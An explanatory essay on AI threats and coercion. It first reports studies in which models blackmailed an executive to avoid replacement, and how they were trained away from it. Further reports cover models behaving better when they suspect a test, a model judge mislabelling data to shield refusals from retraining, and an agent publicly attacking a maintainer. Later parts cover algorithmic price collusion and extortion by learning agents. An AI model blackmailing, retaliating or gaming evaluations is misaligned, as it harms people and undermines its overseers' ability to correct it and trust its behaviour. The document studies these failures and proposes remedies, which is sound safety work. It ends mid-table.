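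The best-documented attempt to train language models not to make threats concerns blackmail. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an AI agent that monitored email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. Its instructions included a goal, usually to serve American interests. From the emails, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals.

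This was a single encounter, so it tests for threats but provides little evidence about retaliation in repeated games. Alex had no earlier rounds with Kyle and no later ones in which a reputation for toughness could help. The threat was still explicit. Claude Opus 4, for example, wrote that it would send details of the affair to Kyle's colleagues and others if he went ahead, and keep them secret if he cancelled.

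Anthropic ran each model 100 times with the conflicting goal and 100 times without it. In the runs without it, Alex had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities.

| Model | Blackmail rate with replacement and a goal conflict | Blackmail rate with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
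| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

Removing the goal conflict stopped GPT-4.1 from blackmailing at all but made little difference to Opus 4. When Anthropic removed both the conflict and the replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. These rates are not estimates of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use, because Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenario to make its own models misbehave. It had also closed off milder options by making Kyle's superiors unreachable and implying that colleagues had already failed to persuade him.

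When Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, among other prohibitions, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is still high. Instructions can also increase blackmail. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, an April 2026 post on LessWrong, reports the same test on seven smaller models. Adding three lines that encouraged the models to use all available information, including personal information, raised the blackmail rate from 18% to 68% for Ministral 8B and from 28% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B. A model that rarely blackmails under one prompt can therefore do so often under another.

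### Training with reasons

Nobody had told the models to blackmail Kyle, so the behaviour must have come from their training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded the behaviour or had left a gap in its safety training, and concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned from human text, which includes many science fiction stories about AI systems that refuse to be switched off.

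Two results suggest that the model more likely learned to blackmail by imitating texts in its training data than through an accidental reward. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on new stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Neither result shows which texts taught the model to blackmail.

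Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to close the gap in Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests of whether the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

| Added training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
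| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first attempt lowered the rate by only seven percentage points, even though every example showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like the ones in the tests. To get better examples, the researchers added instructions about values such as honesty and respect for rules when they generated the responses, then deleted those instructions before training. The earlier responses had often just ignored the opportunity to misbehave, but the new ones explained why the assistant would not take it.

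The advice data worked as well with less than a twentieth of the text, although it was quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helped the user think it through. The assistant never faced the dilemma itself and used no tools. The benefit depended on the quality of the assistant's answers. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no added data.

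Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, and on fictional stories about AI systems that acted well. In separate experiments, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety chats also helped, but less, even though the tools were useless for the task.

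These results are encouraging because the advice and the stories did not have to describe threats in advance to discourage them. They also suggest that penalizing each observed threat would not work very well. But the experiments measured three kinds of misconduct together, and blackmail for self-preservation is only one kind of threat.

Developers also use language models to select and label training data, and the labels can be biased. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds in every case, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt attached that consequence to the other label instead,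 the model gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls. A stricter definition reduced the 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then often declined to give a label.

The researchers chose cases that Claude models tend to care about and did not test labels for threats. Still, a judge that considered a threat justified might protect it in the same way. Anyone who uses a model to filter threats out of training data should check a sample of its labels by hand.

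### Narrow training and recognised tests

Training on scenarios that resemble the tests can hide a problem instead of solving it. Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but according to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The experimental model they trained on advice also did better on a broad automated safety assessment than the models they trained on test-like scenarios. They therefore prefer training data that look nothing like the test.

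A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to first consider whether its situation was real, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. The runs were grouped by what the model said, so the comparison does not prove that its belief caused the difference, and its stated belief may not have been its real one.

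Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* offers more direct evidence. During training, the model's internal signals for fake or fictional content grew stronger when it read these tests. When researchers suppressed signals linked to recognising a test, misbehaviour increased in some settings. Even in the worst case, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, so recognising the tests seems to explain only part of its improvement.

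Removing the runs in which a model mentions a test does not solve this, because the model may suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. In runs where Claude chose not to blackmail and voiced no suspicion, the translations included statements such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The method sometimes invents details, so a single translation is weak evidence, but signs of suspicion appeared in 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding and in less than 1% of real conversations.

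This affects how to interpret the best-known claim about the training, that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5. In a system card passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explains that the model often recognised the scenarios as tests, so it did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency. Anthropic reports that the later Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

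An outside group has repeated the tests with similar results. *From 8B to Frontier*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, covers 22 models from nine developers. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 misbehaved in at most 1% of runs under every prompt, including one that said no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 still misbehaved often. The permissive prompts that had brought out blackmail in smaller models did not do so in those five models, which is good evidence that the improvement does not depend on one wording. However, the models may have behaved well because they recognised the scenario, which had been public for almost a year.

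### Threats outside the blackmail tests

Training against blackmail seems to have left much of Claude's other strategic behaviour in place, including retaliation in repeated games. Opus 4.6 almost never blackmailed anyone in the outside tests, but it nearly always answered a defection with a defection in Affonso's games, and it took advantage of a more cooperative agent in the diners' game.

Anthropic had already adopted the new training methods when it released Opus 4.8, but the model frequently threatened competing vending machines with price wars. These threats differ from blackmail over an affair in ways that may affect a model's behaviour. Blackmail is recognisably wrong, whereas a warning about prices looks like ordinary business, and the vending agents also had rivals to beat. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning and would not stop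 a model from learning to cheat in training environments that encourage cheating. Presumably, the methods also would not stop a model from learning to make threats in environments where threats increase the reward. Collusion fell from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, though better training may not be the reason.

Newer models also fail in ways the original tests did not cover. Lynch and colleagues searched for such failures in simulated workplaces. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. The user wanted the threat, so training a model not to use blackmail to protect itself might not prevent this.

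Lynch and colleagues also describe a case from outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintained matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent retaliated by publishing an article that attacked him personally, to pressure him into reversing the decision. It was not facing shutdown and had no secret to use against him.

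## Limiting what agents can condition on or commit to

An agent trained not to make threats may still make them in a setting its developers did not foresee. A designer or regulator can instead remove the abilities that threats depend on. An agent can't punish a rival for past actions it can't detect, and if it can't bind itself to a future action, its only credible threats are those it would want to carry out anyway. But an agent also needs memory and commitment to defend itself.

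### Keeping rivals' prices out of the algorithm

For markets, the most direct restriction is to bar pricing algorithms from using competitors' prices. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) explains that tacit collusion is lawful partly because it is hard to prove, since firms that raise prices together may just be responding to the same market conditions. The older remedies, such as having judges set prices or limiting their publication, would also do more harm than good. Sethi argues that courts can more easily get around both problems when firms use pricing algorithms. A ban on one input is much narrower than those remedies and would still let customers compare prices.

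MacKay and Weinstein (2022) considered a ban on pricing algorithms that use rivals' prices. Firms could still use data on costs, stock, seasons and customers, and could change prices as often as they liked. But firms also learn about the market from their rivals' prices, and without this information a cautious firm might charge more. The ban would also be difficult to enforce, because a regulator would probably have to review the algorithms and firms would have a strong incentive to evade the rule.

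An algorithm could also detect a price cut without seeing its rival's price. Suppose both firms in the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated charge 1.78, and one cuts its price to 1.58. By the demand formula, the other firm's sales fall by about a third, from 0.41 to 0.27. An algorithm that remembers its own sales could learn to respond to such a drop with a price cut of its own. An effective ban would therefore have to restrict recent sales data as well, which would make firms slower to respond to real changes in demand.

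This restriction makes more sense in markets, where customers pay for the firms' ability to retaliate, than in games where retaliation protects cooperators.

### Speed and commitment

A firm can coerce a rival more effectively if it can react quickly and commit to its reaction. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, modelled a firm whose algorithm can respond to its rival's price before the rival can change it again. The firm rarely reprograms the algorithm, so the firm is committed to the response. If the rival charges a target price, the algorithm keeps its own price high. Otherwise, it sets the most profitable price given the rival's, which usually means undercutting the rival.

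The rival in this model cares only about current-period profit, so the usual threat of a future price war would not affect it. The table shows a numerical example in which production costs nothing.

| What the firm with the algorithm can do | Its price | Rival's price | Its profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither react first nor commit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commit only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
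| React instantly only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| For comparison, two colluding firms | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With both abilities, the firm gains 0.46 over ordinary competition and its rival gains 0.01. This extortion leaves customers worse off than if the two firms colluded. Taking away either ability returns prices most of the way to the competitive level.

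The rival does not even need to know that the algorithm exists. In another version of the model, the rival keeps moving its price in whichever direction raises its profit, while the algorithm sets a price proportional to the rival's. Whenever the rival lowers its price, the algorithm lowers its own, so the rival gains few customers and learns to charge more. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) had already found that simple algorithms that react to rivals' prices can raise prices without collusion.

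MacKay and Weinstein prefer to have all firms change prices at the same time and to limit how often they can do so, for example to once a day. A regulator could enforce this without reading any code. If the interval were long enough, algorithms could keep prices high only by punishing undercutting with large, sudden price cuts, which regulators and consumer groups could easily detect.

The evidence from petrol stations is mixed. Since 2009, Austria has allowed stations to raise prices only once a day but to cut them at any time. Western Australia makes stations announce each day's price in advance and keep it for 24 hours. MacKay and Weinstein cite one study that found prices fell in Austria and did not change significantly in Western Australia, and another that found margins rose substantially in Western Australia.

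The Western Australian rule is closer to their proposal, so the second study is a real concern. Limiting firms to one price a day only delays retaliation until the next day. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners also set prices at the same time, and many still learned to punish price cuts. Publishing everyone's prices, as both places do, makes such punishment easier.

### Changing what agents learn from

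Designers can also change which experiences an agent learns from. The Q-learners in the original market used each experience once, as it happened. With random experience replay, an agent stores its recent experiences and learns from a random sample of them. *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay* (Han, 2021) tested this in the same market, replacing the Q-table with a small neural network trained on random samples of 128 experiences from the last 2,000 periods.

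After a million periods, the agents charged between 1.43 and 1.63. One of them averaged about 1.50, close to the competitive price of 1.47. When Han forced one agent to cut its price, both returned to their usual prices in the next period. Their policies did not depend on past prices, so they had not learned to punish price cuts.

Han attributes this to the random sampling. When agents learn from consecutive periods, each can follow gradual changes in the other's pricing, which helps them coordinate. Random samples disrupt this by mixing in old experiences. But when Han's agents learned from the latest 128 periods, their prices rose only slightly above 1.51, far short of the 1.78 that was most common among the original Q-learners. Most of the fall in prices therefore seems to come from replacing the table with a network trained on batches, not from random sampling. With a Q-table, random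 sampling lowered prices, but a considerable share of them stayed high.

The low prices were also fragile. Han had each agent remember only the periods in which it had not earned more than its rival, as a firm focused on its ranking might. Both agents then settled on a price of 1.79 after about 375,000 periods, again without learning to punish. An agent with ordinary random replay also charged more when its rival was a traditional Q-learner. Firms could therefore undo the benefit with small changes to the code, and a test for punishment would not reveal the change.

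### Games with a known end

Another option is to limit how long agents interact. By backward induction, agents that know which round is last should defect in every round. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) tested whether learning agents do this. Two simulated airlines sold a limited number of seats over 20 periods before departure. The agents saw the latest prices and the remaining seats, but remembered nothing from earlier flights.

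The agents still learned to collude. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly, agents trained with proximal policy optimisation averaged 0.43. Agents trained with deep Q-networks, which also use experience replay, averaged 0.23. A larger store of experiences made them collude more, which is another reason to doubt that replay reliably prevents collusion. The deep Q-network agents raised their prices gradually after the start of each episode and cut them near the end.

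The agents had evidently learned that nobody can punish a late price cut, but not the rest of the backward induction. The prisoner's dilemma shows why the rest is hard to learn. If nobody discounts later rounds, defecting on a grim-trigger partner gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each remaining round, so at first an agent can raise its total only by defecting in the last round. Defecting in the second-to-last round becomes profitable only after the partner has learned to defect in the last one. The agents have to learn each earlier defection in turn this way, while exploring less and less.

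When Friedrich and colleagues forced a deep Q-network agent to change its price early or halfway through an episode, its rival reacted only slightly. The agent broke even over the episode, and the rival lost 0.2% of its profit. The learned policies did respond to a rival's price cuts with lower prices, which amounts to mild punishment. Longer episodes led to more collusion, which suggests that shorter ones would help, but making the end predictable isn't enough to prevent collusion.

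Disrupting the learning process worked better. Designers often speed up training by collecting experience from several copies of an environment at once. When Friedrich and colleagues did this, the agents adapted to one another less easily and ended up competing.

### Punishments that end

A designer who wants to keep some retaliation can limit how long it lasts. Suppose a defection leads to k rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again, as in All-or-None, where k is 2. With the standard payoffs, the defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so the punishment deters defection if

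2(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 2, or δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

The table gives the lowest δ that satisfies this condition. The last column shows what each player loses at δ = 0.9 if the punishment starts by mistake.

| Rounds of punishment | Lowest δ that deters defection | Loss from a mistaken punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 7.4 |
| For ever | 0.5 | 18 |

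Three rounds deter nearly as many players as permanent punishment does, and a mistake costs only about a quarter as much.

A short punishment also makes exploitation harder to sustain. Consider Ann and Bob again, where Bob always cooperates and Ann defects in every second round. If Bob defects in a round when Ann cooperates, he gains 2. During the punishment he gets 1 per round instead of an average of 1.5, so he loses only 0.5 per round on average. At δ = 0.9, it takes eight rounds of punishment to deter him, and two rounds never suffice, however patient he is. But two rounds are enough to sustain equal cooperation if δ is at least 0.618. Ann could still exploit Bob by defecting occasionally.

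In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built agents that forgive in this way, for games where no single move counts as defection. They trained a cooperative policy, which maximises the total reward of both players, and a selfish policy, which maximises the agent's own reward. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and simulates how much its partner gains by departing from it. When these gains exceed a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then cooperates again.

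They tested these agents in the Coin Game, in which taking the other player's coins harms that player. The table compares them with three alternatives. Grim trigger here means switching permanently to the selfish policy after any departure from the expected move.

| Strategy | Points against a copy of itself | Points against a selfish player, compared with playing selfishly | Partner's gain from always cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
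|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Forgiving agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only the forgiving agent made cooperation worthwhile for its partner. Grim trigger did no better than selfish play because it treated every unexpected move as a defection, even though there are many harmless ways to collect a coin. The forgiving agent responded only to whether its partner had gained. New learners trained against it learned to cooperate, but a partner that always defects can exploit it each time it returns to cooperation.

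Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, extended the idea to agents that keep learning while they play. Their agent tests statistically whether its partner is learning to maximise their joint reward. If not, it punishes the partner for one 20-step episode. It announces the punishment so that a partner of the same type doesn't mistake it for a defection and retaliate. The agent cooperated with copies of itself, and an opponent designed to evade its test eventually cooperated too.

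Clifton and Riché trained a punishment policy to minimise the partner's reward, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents only stop cooperating. An agent that has learned to do as much damage as possible would be more dangerous if someone changed the rule for when it punishes. In both studies, the designers wrote that rule, so the agents did not discover retaliation by themselves.

### Platforms and contracts

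Outside rules can make punishment less effective without changing the agents. An online marketplace can favour cheaper sellers in its "buy box", the part of a page that promotes one seller's offer. If both firms in the simulated market charge 1.78 and one cuts its price to 1.74, that firm's profit normally rises by about 4%, from 0.32 to 0.34. If the platform shows customers only the cheaper offer, the firm's profit rises to 0.55.

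Such a rule also makes price wars more damaging, because a firm sells nothing when its rival undercuts it. If the platform picks a seller at random when prices are equal, each firm earns about 0.28 on average by keeping its price at 1.78. By undercutting slightly, it can earn about 0.55 once, then almost nothing if a permanent price war follows. The rule therefore raises the δ above which collusion is possible from about 0.24 to about 0.5, but the algorithms in these experiments typically use a δ of 0.95. To protect a firm from retaliation after it cuts its price, a platform could also let it keep the buy box for a while, even if its rival then undercuts it.

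Brown and MacKay cite work by Johnson and co-authors on how platforms can steer demand to increase competition between colluding algorithms. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to find platform rules that prevented collusion between sellers that were also trained with reinforcement learning. The rules still benefited consumers when sellers behaved differently than in training or had costs outside the training range. But this approach depends on the platform wanting low prices. Brown and MacKay find that a platform that prioritizes sellers' profits has an incentive to give some sellers fast algorithms with commitment.

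Enforceable contracts add a commitment instead of removing one. Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract that makes a defector give the other agent 3 points. Defecting on a cooperator now earns 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0. If both defect, the transfers cancel and each still gets 1. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, even in a single round between agents with no memory.

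Agents can also use contracts to exploit each other. If Ann can make a final offer, she can demand that Bob also give her 1.9 points per round in exchange for her signing. Bob would get 1.1, slightly more than the 1 he gets from mutual defection, and Ann would get 4.9. Schelling's house buyer also gained his advantage through an enforceable agreement, his bet with a third party. Whoever enforces contracts between agents could refuse to enforce such bets, but that wouldn't stop Ann from making her offer.

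### High prices without threats

Restrictions on threats rest on the assumption that self-interested firms would compete if they could not threaten each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that this assumption can fail. In its model, one seller first adopts a no-regret learning algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The other seller then chooses a pricing policy that ignores everything the first seller does. Prices can still end up near the monopoly level, and the two strategies can form a stable equilibrium.

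A simple example shows how prices can rise in this way. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, at whole-dollar prices. A customer pays up to $10, buys from the cheaper seller and picks at random if the prices are equal. Ordinary competition would bring the price down to $1 or $2. But suppose seller B tosses a coin each period and charges $5 on heads and $10 on tails. Seller A, the learner, has three main options:

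- Charging $4 always wins the customer and earns $4.
- Charging $5 wins three-quarters of the time and earns $3.75 on average.
- Charging $9 wins half the time and earns $4.50 on average.

Seller A therefore learns to charge $9. The customer pays $5 or $9, an average of $7. A earns $4.50 per period and B earns $2.50, whereas each would earn at most $1 under ordinary competition. B could not earn more by charging a fixed price, because A would learn to undercut it.

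Neither seller punishes the other, so limits on the length of punishments would not help. B's price depends only on a coin flip, and A charges the price that earns it the most. A could learn that price from its own profits without seeing B's prices, so a ban on using rivals' prices would not help either. But A's learning has some of the effect of a threat. If B always charged $8, it would win every customer at first, but A would soon learn to charge $7. B chooses its policy for its effect on what A learns, which makes this a form of opponent shaping.

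*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes auditing the sellers' results instead of looking for threats. The audit measures calibrated regret. For each price a seller charged, it calculates how much more the seller could have earned by charging something else in the periods when it charged that price. In the coin-toss example, A would pass, but B would fail because it could have earned $8 per period by charging $8 while A charged $9. According to the paper, prices cannot stay above the competitive level if both sellers are certain to pass.

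Such an audit could detect high prices whether or not threats support them, although the regulator would need good estimates of how much each firm would have sold at other prices. The audit would be a bad test for agents that should cooperate, because two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate would both fail it. Each could have earned 5 per round instead of 3 by defecting if the other's moves had stayed the same.

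## Penalising harmful influence on other learners

In the coin-toss example, seller B raised prices by influencing what seller A learned. Such influence can also be beneficial, as when Shaper led its partner to learn that cooperation was rewarded. An ordinary shaping objective rewards both kinds of influence, as long as they raise the shaper's own payoff.

*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains why shapers so often learn extortion. It shows that LOLA and several related methods approximate a Stackelberg strategy, the best policy to commit to if the other player will then make its best reply. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that policy is extortion. A new method derived from this idea also seems to have learned to extort. With payoffs from −3 to 0, it averaged −0.73 per round while a naive learner averaged −1.98. To prevent extortion, a designer has to change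 what the shaper maximises.

The simplest change is to subtract a penalty for harmful influence from the shaping objective. No published experiment seems to have tested this, so the formulas below are proposals. In them, λ is the weight of the penalty.

### A penalty on the amount of influence

LOLA maximises V₁ + S, where S = (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁ is the change in the agent's own value that it expects from its partner's next learning step. A designer could penalise the size of this shaping term:

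J = V₁ + S − λ|S|

In the earlier example, where the agent copies its partner to a degree t between 0 and 1 and the partner cooperates half the time, S = η(3.5t − 1.5)(3.5 − 1.5t). At low t the partner is learning to defect, so S is negative. Raising t to 0.43 brings S up to zero and shrinks the penalty, so the agent becomes more reciprocal. Beyond 0.43 the partner would start learning to cooperate, but if λ is above 1, the agent loses by raising t further. It stops at 0.43, where its partner learns nothing, and both keep averaging 2.25 instead of moving towards 3. A smaller λ weakens the agent's incentive to teach cooperation but doesn't remove it.

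To calculate S, the designer needs the partner's parameters and learning rule, or good estimates of them. The implicit baseline is a partner that doesn't change, which leaves a large loophole. Once a victim complies fully, it has nothing more to learn, so S falls to zero and the extorter keeps its unfair share without penalty.

### A penalty on the partner's losses

A designer could instead penalise harm to the partner:

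J = V₁ − λ max(0, B − V₂)

Here V₁ and V₂ are average payoffs after the partner has adapted, and B is a baseline for the partner. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) proposes a similar objective, in which an agent gives up some expected benefit for a larger reduction in expected harm. The table applies two baselines to the standard payoffs. The last column is for the penalty on unequal gains discussed below.

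| Outcome | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Partner's loss if B = 1 | Partner's loss if B = 3 | Agent's lead in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent extorts with χ = 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent cooperates with a defector | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B is the payoff for mutual defection, the extorter incurs no penalty, because its victim gets more than B. This baseline would penalise only harsher exploitation, such as in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment, where the Gemma victim got 0.10. Even there, a shaper could avoid the penalty by leaving its victim exactly 1 and taking 3.67 for itself.

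Suppose B is the payoff for mutual cooperation. Extortion is then worth 3.73 − 1.09λ to the agent and mutual cooperation is worth 3, so cooperation is better when λ is above 2/3. But against a partner that always defects, the agent gets 1 − 2λ by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so it stops retaliating once λ exceeds 1/2. With these payoffs, no fixed B and λ can both deter this extortion and keep retaliation worthwhile.

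A better baseline would depend on how the partner behaves. For example, B could be what the partner's current policy would earn against tit-for-tat. B would then be 3 for a partner that always cooperates and about 1 for one that always defects, so the agent would be penalised for extorting a cooperator but not for retaliating against a defector. The designer would need a good model of the partner's policy to calculate B. The agent could also lower B by teaching its partner to defect more often.

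*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes similar loopholes in penalties on agents that disrupt their surroundings. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In one grid world, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may do some good and then undo it. For example, it rescues a vase from a belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back. A shaper could similarly raise its partner's payoff at first and later take everything above the baseline.

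Their remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, then trace what happens after each to include delayed effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) makes the same comparison with doing nothing, and penalises only negative changes. But no move in the prisoner's dilemma amounts to doing nothing, so the designer would have to choose a move as the baseline. The delayed effects would also have to include everything the partner later learns.

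The designer also has to choose the period over which to count a partner's losses. If every bad round counts, the shaper can't use a short punishment that leaves its partner better off in the long run, but if only the total counts, it can be generous early and exploit its partner later. Averaging over partners has a similar problem, since generosity to some can hide the exploitation of others. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the averaging problem by defining harm for each individual, as how much less that individual gets than another action would have given it.

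### A penalty on unequal gains

The third proposal penalises the agent for gaining more than its partner:

J = V₁ − λ max(0, (V₁ − d₁) − (V₂ − d₂))

The fallbacks d₁ and d₂ are what each agent would get without cooperation, which is 1 with the standard payoffs. The χ = 3 extorter gains 2.73 over its fallback and its victim gains 0.91, a lead of 1.82. With a penalty of weight λ on that lead, extortion is worth 3.73 − 1.82λ. Mutual cooperation is worth 3, so the penalty deters extortion when λ is above 0.4, and this threshold is the same for every other χ. The penalty does not reduce the value of retaliation in this game, because neither player leads when both defect, so the agent can still defend itself.

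The formula resembles the guilt term that Hughes and colleagues used, but leaves out their envy term, which can lead to spite.

The designer must measure both agents' payoffs in comparable units, which is hard if one agent earns money and the other saves its user time. The fallbacks are also easy to manipulate. If the agent can hold its partner to −3 and the designer uses that as the partner's fallback, the partner's gain becomes 4.91 and the penalty on extortion disappears. Nozick's slave owner gains a similar advantage if people judge his proposal against the usual morning beating.

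The penalty can also prevent unequal arrangements that benefit both sides. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gave the shaper 6, the shaper received 5.88 and its partner 2.86. With λ above about 1.6, the shaper would prefer mutual defection to this result. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered simply rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, but in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperates and its partner defects.

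Levi and colleagues came closest to testing a penalty on the gap between players' payoffs. They built a shaper that could maximise its own payoff, the payoff of whichever player was worse off, or −|V₁ − V₂|, which measures only equality. Over many episodes, the shaper learned which of these objectives gave it the highest payoff. When two such shapers played chicken, they switched from maximising their own payoffs to a mixture of the other two objectives, and avoided the crashes that LOLA agents suffer. Against a naive learner, the shaper went back to maximising its own payoff. An agent that can choose its own objective will therefore be fair only when that increases its own payoff, so a designer who wants to protect naive learners has to impose the penalty.

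### Training with a mix of partners

Designers can also change whom the agent trains with instead of changing the reward. Meulemans and colleagues mixed in naive learners, and Weis and colleagues mixed in random fixed strategies. Both additions led agents to cooperate with one another, and Weis and colleagues got this result with two different training algorithms. Neither approach needs a baseline or a measure of harm.

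But training in mixed groups protects only partners that can shape the agent in return. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained this way still extorted naive learners, which they recognised solely from how they played. Leaving naive learners out of training doesn't solve this, because the agents then keep defecting against each other.

### Advantage Alignment

A method called Advantage Alignment makes an agent's influence on its partner depend on how well the interaction has gone for the agent. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, start from the advantage of a move, which is how much better the move is than the agent's average from the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes moves with a high advantage for the agent, A₁, more probable. The new method replaces A₁ with

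A*(t) = A₁(t) + βδ · [Σ δᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t)

where the sum runs over earlier rounds k, A₂ is the advantage for the partner, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose β is 1, δ is 0.9 and only one earlier round matters. If that round went badly for the agent, with an advantage of −1, the bracket is −0.9. Defecting now, with an advantage of −2 for the partner, adds 0.9 × (−0.9) × (−2) = 1.62 to A*, so training makes retaliation more probable. If the earlier round had gone well, the same defection would lose 1.62.

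In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. Nobody specified that policy, but the formula directly rewards reciprocity, so this is weaker evidence of discovery than the retaliation of ordinary Q-learners. Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't disturb stable cooperation, but it also doesn't move agents out of mutual defection once they have settled there.

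The method scales better than LOLA. In a game where seven agents share apple bushes that they can strip bare, five copies of the best agent from ten training runs played with two greedy agents. They scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for larger groups that sums the extra term over all the other agents. The bracket is the same for each of them, so an agent treated badly by one partner also gets a reason to harm partners that cooperated.

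*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Qwen 2.5, a seven-billion-parameter language model. In one game, two agents repeatedly divide items that may be worth 1 to one of them and 10 to the other. In another, the agents exchange messages before dividing coins, and each has private information about who values the coins more. The table gives average payoffs per round. In the first game, the cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed rules. In the second, the cooperators were trained on the pair's total reward and the greedy agents on their own reward.

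| Pair | Dividing items | Dividing coins with messages |
|---|---|---|
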